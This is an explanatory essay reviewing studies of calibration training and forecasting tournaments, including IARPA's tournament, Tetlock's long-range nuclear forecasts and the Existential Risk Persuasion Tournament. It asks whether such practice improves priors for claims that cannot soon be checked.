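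| | Overconfidence on hard slides, in points | Overconfidence on easy slides, in points | Correct on hard slides | Resolution on hard slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on calibration | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 56% → 58% | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 57% → 71% | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 58% → 60% | 0.055 → 0.056 |

Feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't help students tell the periods apart. The lecture did, but on the easy slides their confidence rose even more than their accuracy. Stone and Opel think this was a reasonable mistake, because the students knew they had learned something but couldn't tell how much without feedback.

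The feedback mostly worked by making students avoid extreme answers. The other groups used 0% and 100% more than any other answers, while students who got feedback mostly stayed between 30% and 70%. The experimenters had advised them to be careful with extreme answers, so they may just have followed that advice. The benefit over the untrained group was only borderline significant on the hard slides and could have been due to chance on the easy ones.

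Stone and Opel describe an older experiment in which psychologists and students answered questions about a man called Joseph Kidd as they learned more about him. Their confidence rose, but their accuracy hardly changed. The same could easily happen to someone who has spent months reading about an unprecedented claim, and nobody can give them a score that would reveal it.

### Does it carry over to other subjects?

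Training on quiz questions is useful for priors only if it changes how people judge other things. *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 54 students and recent graduates of a petroleum school in Australia. Participants first answered general knowledge questions by giving ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Twenty-five of them then received by email their results, an explanation of overconfidence and advice to give wider ranges. Everyone then gave ranges for more general knowledge questions and some about petroleum engineering.

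Before training, the trained group's 80% ranges contained the answer 42% of the time. After training, this rose to 59% for general knowledge questions, still far below 80%. For petroleum engineering questions it was 50%, almost exactly the same as in the untrained group.

The trained group did no better than the untrained group on petroleum questions, but it did better than it had on the first test. Babadimas and colleagues conclude that the training carried over to petroleum questions only partly, if at all. They suggest that people didn't recognise that the lesson also applied to their own field. The result is only suggestive, because the study was small and the researchers moved two people from the trained group to the untrained group when they seemed not to have read the feedback.

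More than half the participants had already taken a course that taught calibration, yet they were no better calibrated than the others. This suggests the benefit fades if people don't keep practising, although Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trained group still did well months later.

Babadimas and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on general knowledge made people less overconfident about their eyewitness memories but didn't improve their overall calibration.

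### Seventy intelligence analysts

Most of these experiments used students. Kelly and Mandel tested the Hubbard course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, whose job includes estimating probabilities. One of the analysts' organisations had used the course before and wanted to know whether it worked. The Canadian government bought the licences at the normal price, and the company that sells the course didn't fund the study.

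About a week before the course, each analyst answered 20 true/false questions and 20 range questions about the populations of large cities. A true/false question might state that New York had more people than Tokyo in 2020, and a range question might ask for a 90% confidence range for Toronto's population. The analysts answered a similar set after the course, usually within a few days. The two sets were matched for difficulty or familiarity using results from an earlier experiment.

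Averaged over both kinds of question, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1 after the course. This average overstates how well the course worked, because the analysts were overconfident about their ranges and underconfident about their true/false answers, and these errors partly cancelled out.

Kelly and Mandel's averages and test statistics imply that the analysts' 90% ranges contained the right answer roughly 40% of the time before the course and roughly 75% after it.

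The analysts were already underconfident on the true/false questions, and the course made them more so. They got 80% right before the course and 76% after it, a difference that could be due to chance, but their confidence fell more than their accuracy. The course appeared to help only on the range questions, so testing just one type of question would have given a misleading picture of its effect.

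Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered the analysts' confidence and didn't make them better at judging how much they knew. Better judgment should have made them more confident on the true/false questions, where they had been too cautious.

The course's design makes this explanation plausible. Trainees learn that they will probably be overconfident, and a table of possible results shows two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. In the premortem, people think of reasons why they are wrong, but not why they might be right. Someone who was perfectly calibrated at the start could therefore finish the course underconfident.

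That could be a problem for these analysts, because earlier research by Mandel and a colleague found that Canadian analysts' forecasts at work were already underconfident. Those forecasts resemble the true/false questions more than the ranges, so the course may have improved range estimates, which analysts seldom make, while worsening the true/false kind of judgment that they make all the time.

The study's main weakness is that it had no control group, so some of the change could have come from taking a similar test twice. In Stone and Opel's experiment, overconfidence in the untrained group fell by only two or three points on the second test. Repetition is therefore unlikely to explain the large improvement on ranges, but it could explain part of the smaller change on the true/false questions.

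### Do people learn anything besides lowering their confidence?

Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) warned in *Categorical Confidence* that people might respond to feedback by mechanically lowering their stated probabilities. This would work if the next test were as hard as the training, but it could make people underconfident on an easier one.

Researchers looked for a way to improve people's judgment without hinting at which way to adjust. They asked 175 people to answer 50 questions, sort the answers into three to six piles by how sure they were, and only then give each pile a probability. Sorting the answers first made almost no difference. People were still overconfident by 11 to 14 points, and about 20% of the answers they called certain were wrong.

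Feedback can also push confidence up. Stone and Opel describe an experiment in which people first tried five questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who saw the correct answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who didn't stayed overconfident. In another experiment, people who saw the answers to a vocabulary test became more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing well. People seem to adjust their overall confidence to how well they think they are doing, and a hard quiz usually lowers it.

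As further support for their explanation, Kelly and Mandel point out that analysts' improvement on the ranges was almost uncorrelated with their improvement on the true/false questions (−0.06). If the course had taught a general skill of judging one's own knowledge, Kelly and Mandel would expect analysts who learned more of it to improve more on both.

The missing correlation is weaker evidence against a general skill than it seems, and much weaker than the opposite results on the two kinds of question. If the course had lowered each person's confidence in general, the people whose confidence fell most on one kind of question should also have changed most on the other, but that correlation was close to zero too (−0.10). The tests were also too short to measure individual changes well. With 20 true/false questions and a true accuracy of 80%, a person's score will typically be off by 9 points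 through luck alone. The analysts may also have learned a separate rule for ranges, to make them much wider.

### Training people who make forecasts

Unlike a quiz question, a forecasting question doesn't have an answer yet when someone judges it. Several recent experiments have tested whether short, automated training helps with forecasts.

Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, asked 153 business students to make 52 forecasts of college football games over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the app's more challenging training reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. The training wasn't specific to football, so this is some evidence that it carries over to other subjects. But the effects were small, and the study was exploratory and compared matched groups of students. Gruetzemacher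 and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

In *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023) gave people automated feedback on their forecasts in two experiments, one about baseball games and the other about a version of blackjack in which people predicted whether players would go over the limit. The training lowered confidence in both experiments but clearly improved overall calibration only in the blackjack one. We would expect this if the training mainly lowers confidence, since that helps only as much as people were already overconfident.

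The largest of these experiments found no benefit, although it used quiz questions. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another. Participants chose the larger of two cities and said how confident they were. One group got no feedback, and another learned whether each answer was right. A third also got a score for each answer and, after each block of questions, learned how over- or underconfident they had been.

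The score came from a rule in Greenberg (2018), *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*. Greenberg adapted the logarithmic rule, which penalises people very heavily for being almost certain and wrong, to make it easier for trainees to understand. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. People who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking were better calibrated overall, but they didn't improve more than others.

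Martin and Mandel's study deserves more weight than the smaller studies as evidence about quick automated feedback, because it had many more participants and a control group. It is weaker evidence about intensive training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants discussed their results with an experimenter, and Martin and Mandel say that the methods that have worked usually involve intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. The type of question may matter too. The analysts were underconfident on similar questions about cities, so Martin and Mandel's participants may have had little overconfidence to correct.

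### Using calibration training to correct a prior

Suppose Nora feels 90% sure of a hard-to-test claim, and training has taught her that she is right about 75% of the time when she feels that way. If she says 75% instead, her odds fall by a factor of three, from 9:1 to 3:1. This correction is useful, but small compared with many disagreements about priors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk, the two groups' median odds still differed by a factor of about 210 after eight weeks of discussion.

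The correction also assumes that the new claim is about as hard to judge as the questions in the training. When Nora feels 90% sure, the accurate probability might be only 60% if such claims are harder, or 95% if they are easier. Researchers can measure how hard a quiz question is by counting how many people get it right. Nobody can do that for claims about the origin of the universe, so Nora has to choose which of her own past judgments to use as the reference class.

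Quizzes are even less useful for very small probabilities. Suppose someone gives 200 claims a probability of 0.1%, and all of them turn out false. A calibrated person would get this result 82% of the time, but someone whose 0.1% claims come true 1% of the time would also get it 13% of the time. Testing probabilities of one in a million would take millions of claims.

Poor calibration on a set of claims doesn't always mean that the person judged them badly. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) concluded in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a coherent person who doesn't learn the outcomes along the way should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar claims only if they think the claims are independent. Suppose a physicist gives 60% to each of ten predictions that all depend on the same theory. If the theory is right, all ten will come true, and if it is wrong, none will. The physicist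 knows in advance that the share that comes true won't be 60%, yet 60% may be a sensible probability for each prediction. Claims about an unprecedented event often depend on a shared assumption, so even if the outcomes became known, they might provide little evidence of how well someone had chosen their priors.

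## Does forecasting practice improve priors, even for claims that cannot soon be checked?

Weather forecasters are the usual example of people whose probabilities match how often events happen. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1977 study in which meteorologists' next-day forecasts of rain or snow had an average Brier score of 0.13. In a 1987 study of bridge players, Gideon Keren found that experts were good at judging how likely they were to make a contract (to win the number of tricks they had promised), while amateurs were overconfident.

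Meteorologists and bridge players both see many similar cases and learn the results quickly. A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days can check within a year whether it rained on about 70 of them. A bridge player can play two dozen hands in an evening, and the number of tricks won in each is clear.

Hard-to-test claims can't be checked quickly, and most have few similar cases to learn from. Some are clearly worded, such as the claim that there is life around Sirius, but clear wording alone doesn't let anyone practise. People who want to get better at judging such claims have to practise on other questions and hope that the skill carries over. Questions about world politics are closer to hard-to-test claims than questions about rain or quiz questions are, because each situation is somewhat new, but most political questions have an answer within months.

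### An hour of training

IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 that supplied the data for the rounding study by Friedman and colleagues. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment within that tournament. Each year, volunteers chose which questions to answer from a set of 100 to 150, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to online training that took less than an hour and gave the rest none.

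The training taught people to look for comparison classes (reference classes), average independent estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. Later versions added advice about politics, such as finding out what the most powerful people involved want. These are the average Brier scores:

| Year and training | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
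| 2011–12, scenarios | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2012–13, combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14, with politics | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15, with politics | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

(These scores use Brier's original scale, which doubles them.)

This is better evidence than most of the quiz experiments, because the questions were about real events and the benefit appeared every year. But the analysis includes only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. If the training made weak forecasters more likely to quit, the trained group would look better even if nobody had learned anything. Returning volunteers also stayed in the same group, so the four years aren't four separate experiments.

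It is also unclear which lessons helped. In the first year, some people took a different course that taught them to question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and imagine the best and worst cases. They did as well as those who learned about base rates.

Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often than untrained ones, 1.58 times per question against 1.35 in the first year and 4.27 against 1.90 in the third. Each forecaster's score was an average over every day a question stayed open, so forecasters who kept up with the news had an advantage. Chang and colleagues estimate that the extra updating accounted for part of the benefit of training in those two years. Someone who needs a prior for life around Sirius can't improve it this way, because there may be no news for decades.

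### Did comparison classes make the forecasts better?

Chang and colleagues use the Iraq war to show what a comparison class can add. In 2003, 8 of the world's 194 countries (about 4%) were known or suspected to have nuclear weapons. Including chemical and biological weapons raises the figure to 13%. In the Middle East, 3 of 18 countries (17%) had at least one of the three kinds. American intelligence agencies wrongly reported, with high confidence, that Iraq had such weapons.

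The agencies would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 95 to get from a prior of 17% to 95%. An analyst could reasonably have argued that Iraq belonged to a narrower class with a higher rate because it had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. But Chang and colleagues found no discussion of base rates in the agencies' assessments.

In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick boxes to show which of the ten taught principles they had used. These are some of the average scores, adjusted for how hard each question was (lower is better):

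| Principle ticked | Explanations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Any of the ten | 4,627 | 0.42 |
| None | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |

Forecasts that came with a comparison class did much better than the rest. But forecasters chose when to use one, so the difference may have other causes. Better forecasters may be more inclined to use comparison classes. Forecasters may also report using one when events are following a familiar pattern, which makes forecasting easier whatever the method.

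The last row shows how misleading these averages can be. Post-mortems are associated with worse forecasts, probably because people usually do them after a forecast has gone badly. A proper test would randomly assign some forecasters to look for a comparison class on a given question and others to do something else. Even that would test the method only on questions where people can find such a class.

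### What experience adds

A year of practice seems to improve forecasts less than an hour of training. In the tournament's second year, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans both averaged a score of 0.39 (lower is better). In the third year, the veterans did slightly worse, averaging 0.36 to the newcomers' 0.33. Chang and colleagues found that having taken part before gave no significant benefit in any year.

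This comparison is a little unfair to the veterans. After each year the organisers moved the best 2% of forecasters into separate superforecaster teams, so the remaining veterans no longer included the strongest. Some third-year newcomers had also already practised on rival teams.

Moore and colleagues found the same for calibration. They analysed almost 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 people over the first three years, and people with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than people in their first. Training and teamwork did make a difference:

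| | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training cut overconfidence by about half among people working alone, and the effect lasted the whole forecasting year. As with the quiz courses, more of the change came from lower confidence than from better answers.

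Even the untrained forecasters were only about 4 points overconfident, while a review of earlier research had found an average of 9. They did worst when they felt certain. Across all the groups, about 8% of forecasts gave an outcome a probability of 100%, and those outcomes happened 84% of the time.

Moore and colleagues suspect that regular feedback kept the forecasters well calibrated, since everyone could see their Brier scores and their position on a leaderboard. But they admit that if feedback had taught people calibration, their calibration should have improved with experience, and it was good from the start. They also mention that people may be more careful when they know someone will score them. If so, the same people could be less careful about a claim that nobody will ever score.

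An earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which Moore and colleagues describe, gives some reason to worry that forecasting practice may not improve priors for claims that cannot soon be checked. Political experts were overconfident by 12 points on average, by more than 20 on long-term forecasts in their own field, and by about 3 on short-term forecasts outside it.

Like the quizzes, the tournament provides little evidence about very small probabilities, because IARPA looked for hard questions and tried to avoid events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening.

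### Forecasts for 25 years ahead

Most of the tournament's forecasts were about events one to six months away. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more and found surprisingly little to learn from. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for instance, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, and often nobody had planned to check the results. When a forecast came true, it was usually impossible to tell whether it had been difficult.

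The best long-range evidence comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored them once the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Participants gave the probability that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether various countries would lose territory to a secession or have their borders redrawn. These are the average Brier scores over the three periods, on the same scale as the rain example:

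| | Specialists | Other forecasters | Same probability for every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

The last column shows the score for someone who always gave the overall rate at which changes happened, a rate nobody could have known in advance. Both groups beat that score on both subjects, but specialists beat the others only on nuclear weapons.

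The specialists were hardly better calibrated than the other forecasters on nuclear weapons, but they had higher resolution (0.046 against 0.023), meaning they were better at picking out the countries that would acquire them. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. This fits the results of the art history lecture.

One participant said in 1997 that many countries could build a nuclear bomb but had strong reasons not to. The participant named three exceptions: India and Pakistan, which were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and North Korea, which was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan held nuclear tests the next year, and North Korea held its first in 2006.

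Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than what makes borders change. The nuclear specialists may instead have been lucky, and the study is too small to rule this out. It had 13 forecasters in 1988, including four nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine border specialists. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, two of them within weeks of each other. The 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts also share many outcomes, so they provide much less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests.

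Tetlock and colleagues also chose questions on which long-range forecasters had a reasonable chance of success. Countries rarely change their borders or nuclear status, and 65% of all the answers were zero. The results show that people can sometimes make useful forecasts decades ahead. But these forecasters could draw on comparable countries, known weapons programmes and a history of earlier nuclear powers, which is much more than people have when they need a prior for an unprecedented event.

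### A check that doesn't need an outcome

Long-range forecasts can be incoherent, and researchers can detect this without waiting. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance in five years implies 19% in ten years and 41% in 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who gave 10% or more for the first period usually raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than this. Someone might have a good reason to do so, such as expecting the danger to pass, but people often stay too close to their first number.

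The nuclear specialists' forecasts were the closest to the formula and also the most accurate. This is only weak evidence that coherence identifies accurate forecasters, because specialists were not significantly closer to the formula than others once the researchers took the subject of the forecasts into account. A stronger link would be useful, since anyone can check coherence now, even for a claim about the year 2100. But coherence does not determine which prior to start with.

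### The record on nuclear war

In 1997, Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

There was no nuclear attack in the first 25 years, so the specialists have the better Brier score so far, 0.01 against 0.06. This is very little evidence that they judged the risk better. Their forecasts implied an 89% probability of 25 years without an attack, and the others' forecasts implied 82%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no attack in that period.

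A single attack before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists a score of 0.85 and the others 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the same reversal will happen to top forecasters whenever a disaster occurs that they had dismissed more firmly than everyone else.

The two groups gave almost the same probabilities for the longer periods, so knowing which group has the better record doesn't help anyone choose between their forecasts for 2097.

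### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to assessing threats to humanity, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for the long-run outcome. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that tried to reward good reasoning as well as accuracy.

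From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Most of the experts specialized in fields related to these threats. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and they also predicted each other's forecasts. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

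| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and with payment offered for persuading others. The smaller adversarial collaboration on AI the next year also brought participants' views only slightly closer together.

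Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think that participants looked for evidence that supported their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when results were unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried others were.

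That explanation is plausible, but coherent people with different priors can also keep disagreeing when the evidence is weak. Someone who expects AI to be safe for a few years and dangerous after that would make the same pattern of forecasts without being biased.

The format may not have helped either. In comments on the announcement, several participants said they had discussed everything in written threads with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details by then. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where concern about such risks is common. So the difference between the groups may partly reflect who agreed to take part and who stayed.

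The estimates may depend heavily on the format in which people are asked to give them. In a separate survey of the public, asking for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage produced estimates about a million times lower. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, because they had thought about the question before or were used to probabilities. A commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could change the experts' and superforecasters' estimates enormously.

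The organisers hoped that some early measure could serve as a proxy for accuracy until the outcomes are known. One candidate is how well people predict other participants' forecasts. Participants who did this better gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. But people can be good at predicting what others think about extinction without being any better at judging whether it will happen.

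### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did far better than educated members of the public.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*:

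| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios together would be a mistake, because all four questions were partly about how fast AI would improve.

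The superforecasters were closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend method. The simple methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

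This is a good reason to start from a trend when there is one, but it doesn't help much with human extinction. A method that predicts no change gives extinction a probability of zero every year, and its forecasts will match the outcome in every year that humanity survives, even if the risk is high.

### Can short-run accuracy settle a long-run disagreement?

The Forecasting Research Institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their views about 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

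Selecting the participants with the best short-run scores therefore gives no clear reason to raise or lower an estimate of extinction risk. Neither the worried nor the unworried participants can cite these scores as evidence for their side, although people often argue that a forecaster's good record should settle such questions.

Researchers could compare short-run accuracy only with people's beliefs about long-run questions, not with the accuracy of those beliefs, because nobody knows the long-run answers yet. The result therefore doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions.

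A correlation can also miss a pattern that isn't a steady rise or fall. Suppose the best forecasters all put the chance of extinction at 3%, while half of the others say 0.3% and half say 30%. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the estimates would be zero, even though only the best forecasters all agreed.

The sample was also too small to rule out a weak relationship. With 169 people, a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction could easily be due to chance, and with fewer people the range would be wider. Luck in the accuracy scores makes a real relationship harder to see:

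observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the differences in scores that reflects skill)

If 30% of the differences between people's scores came from skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.14. The actual share from skill is unknown, but it could be low because there were only 38 questions, and several depended on the same trends. Most participants were also experts or proven forecasters, so they probably differed less in skill than people in general.

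The choice of questions matters too. Avital Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute noted in 2023 that experts and superforecasters had agreed on many of the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were meant to predict. Two people who make the same forecasts for 2024 will get the same score, whatever they think about 2100. We should therefore expect a near-zero correlation from such questions, even if one side is right about the long run.

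More questions can be scored in 2030, and some will better show which group forecast more accurately. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. The institute also plans to check whether the people who did well on the first questions do well on those for 2030 and 2050, which would be a much more direct test of how far into the future forecasting skill extends.
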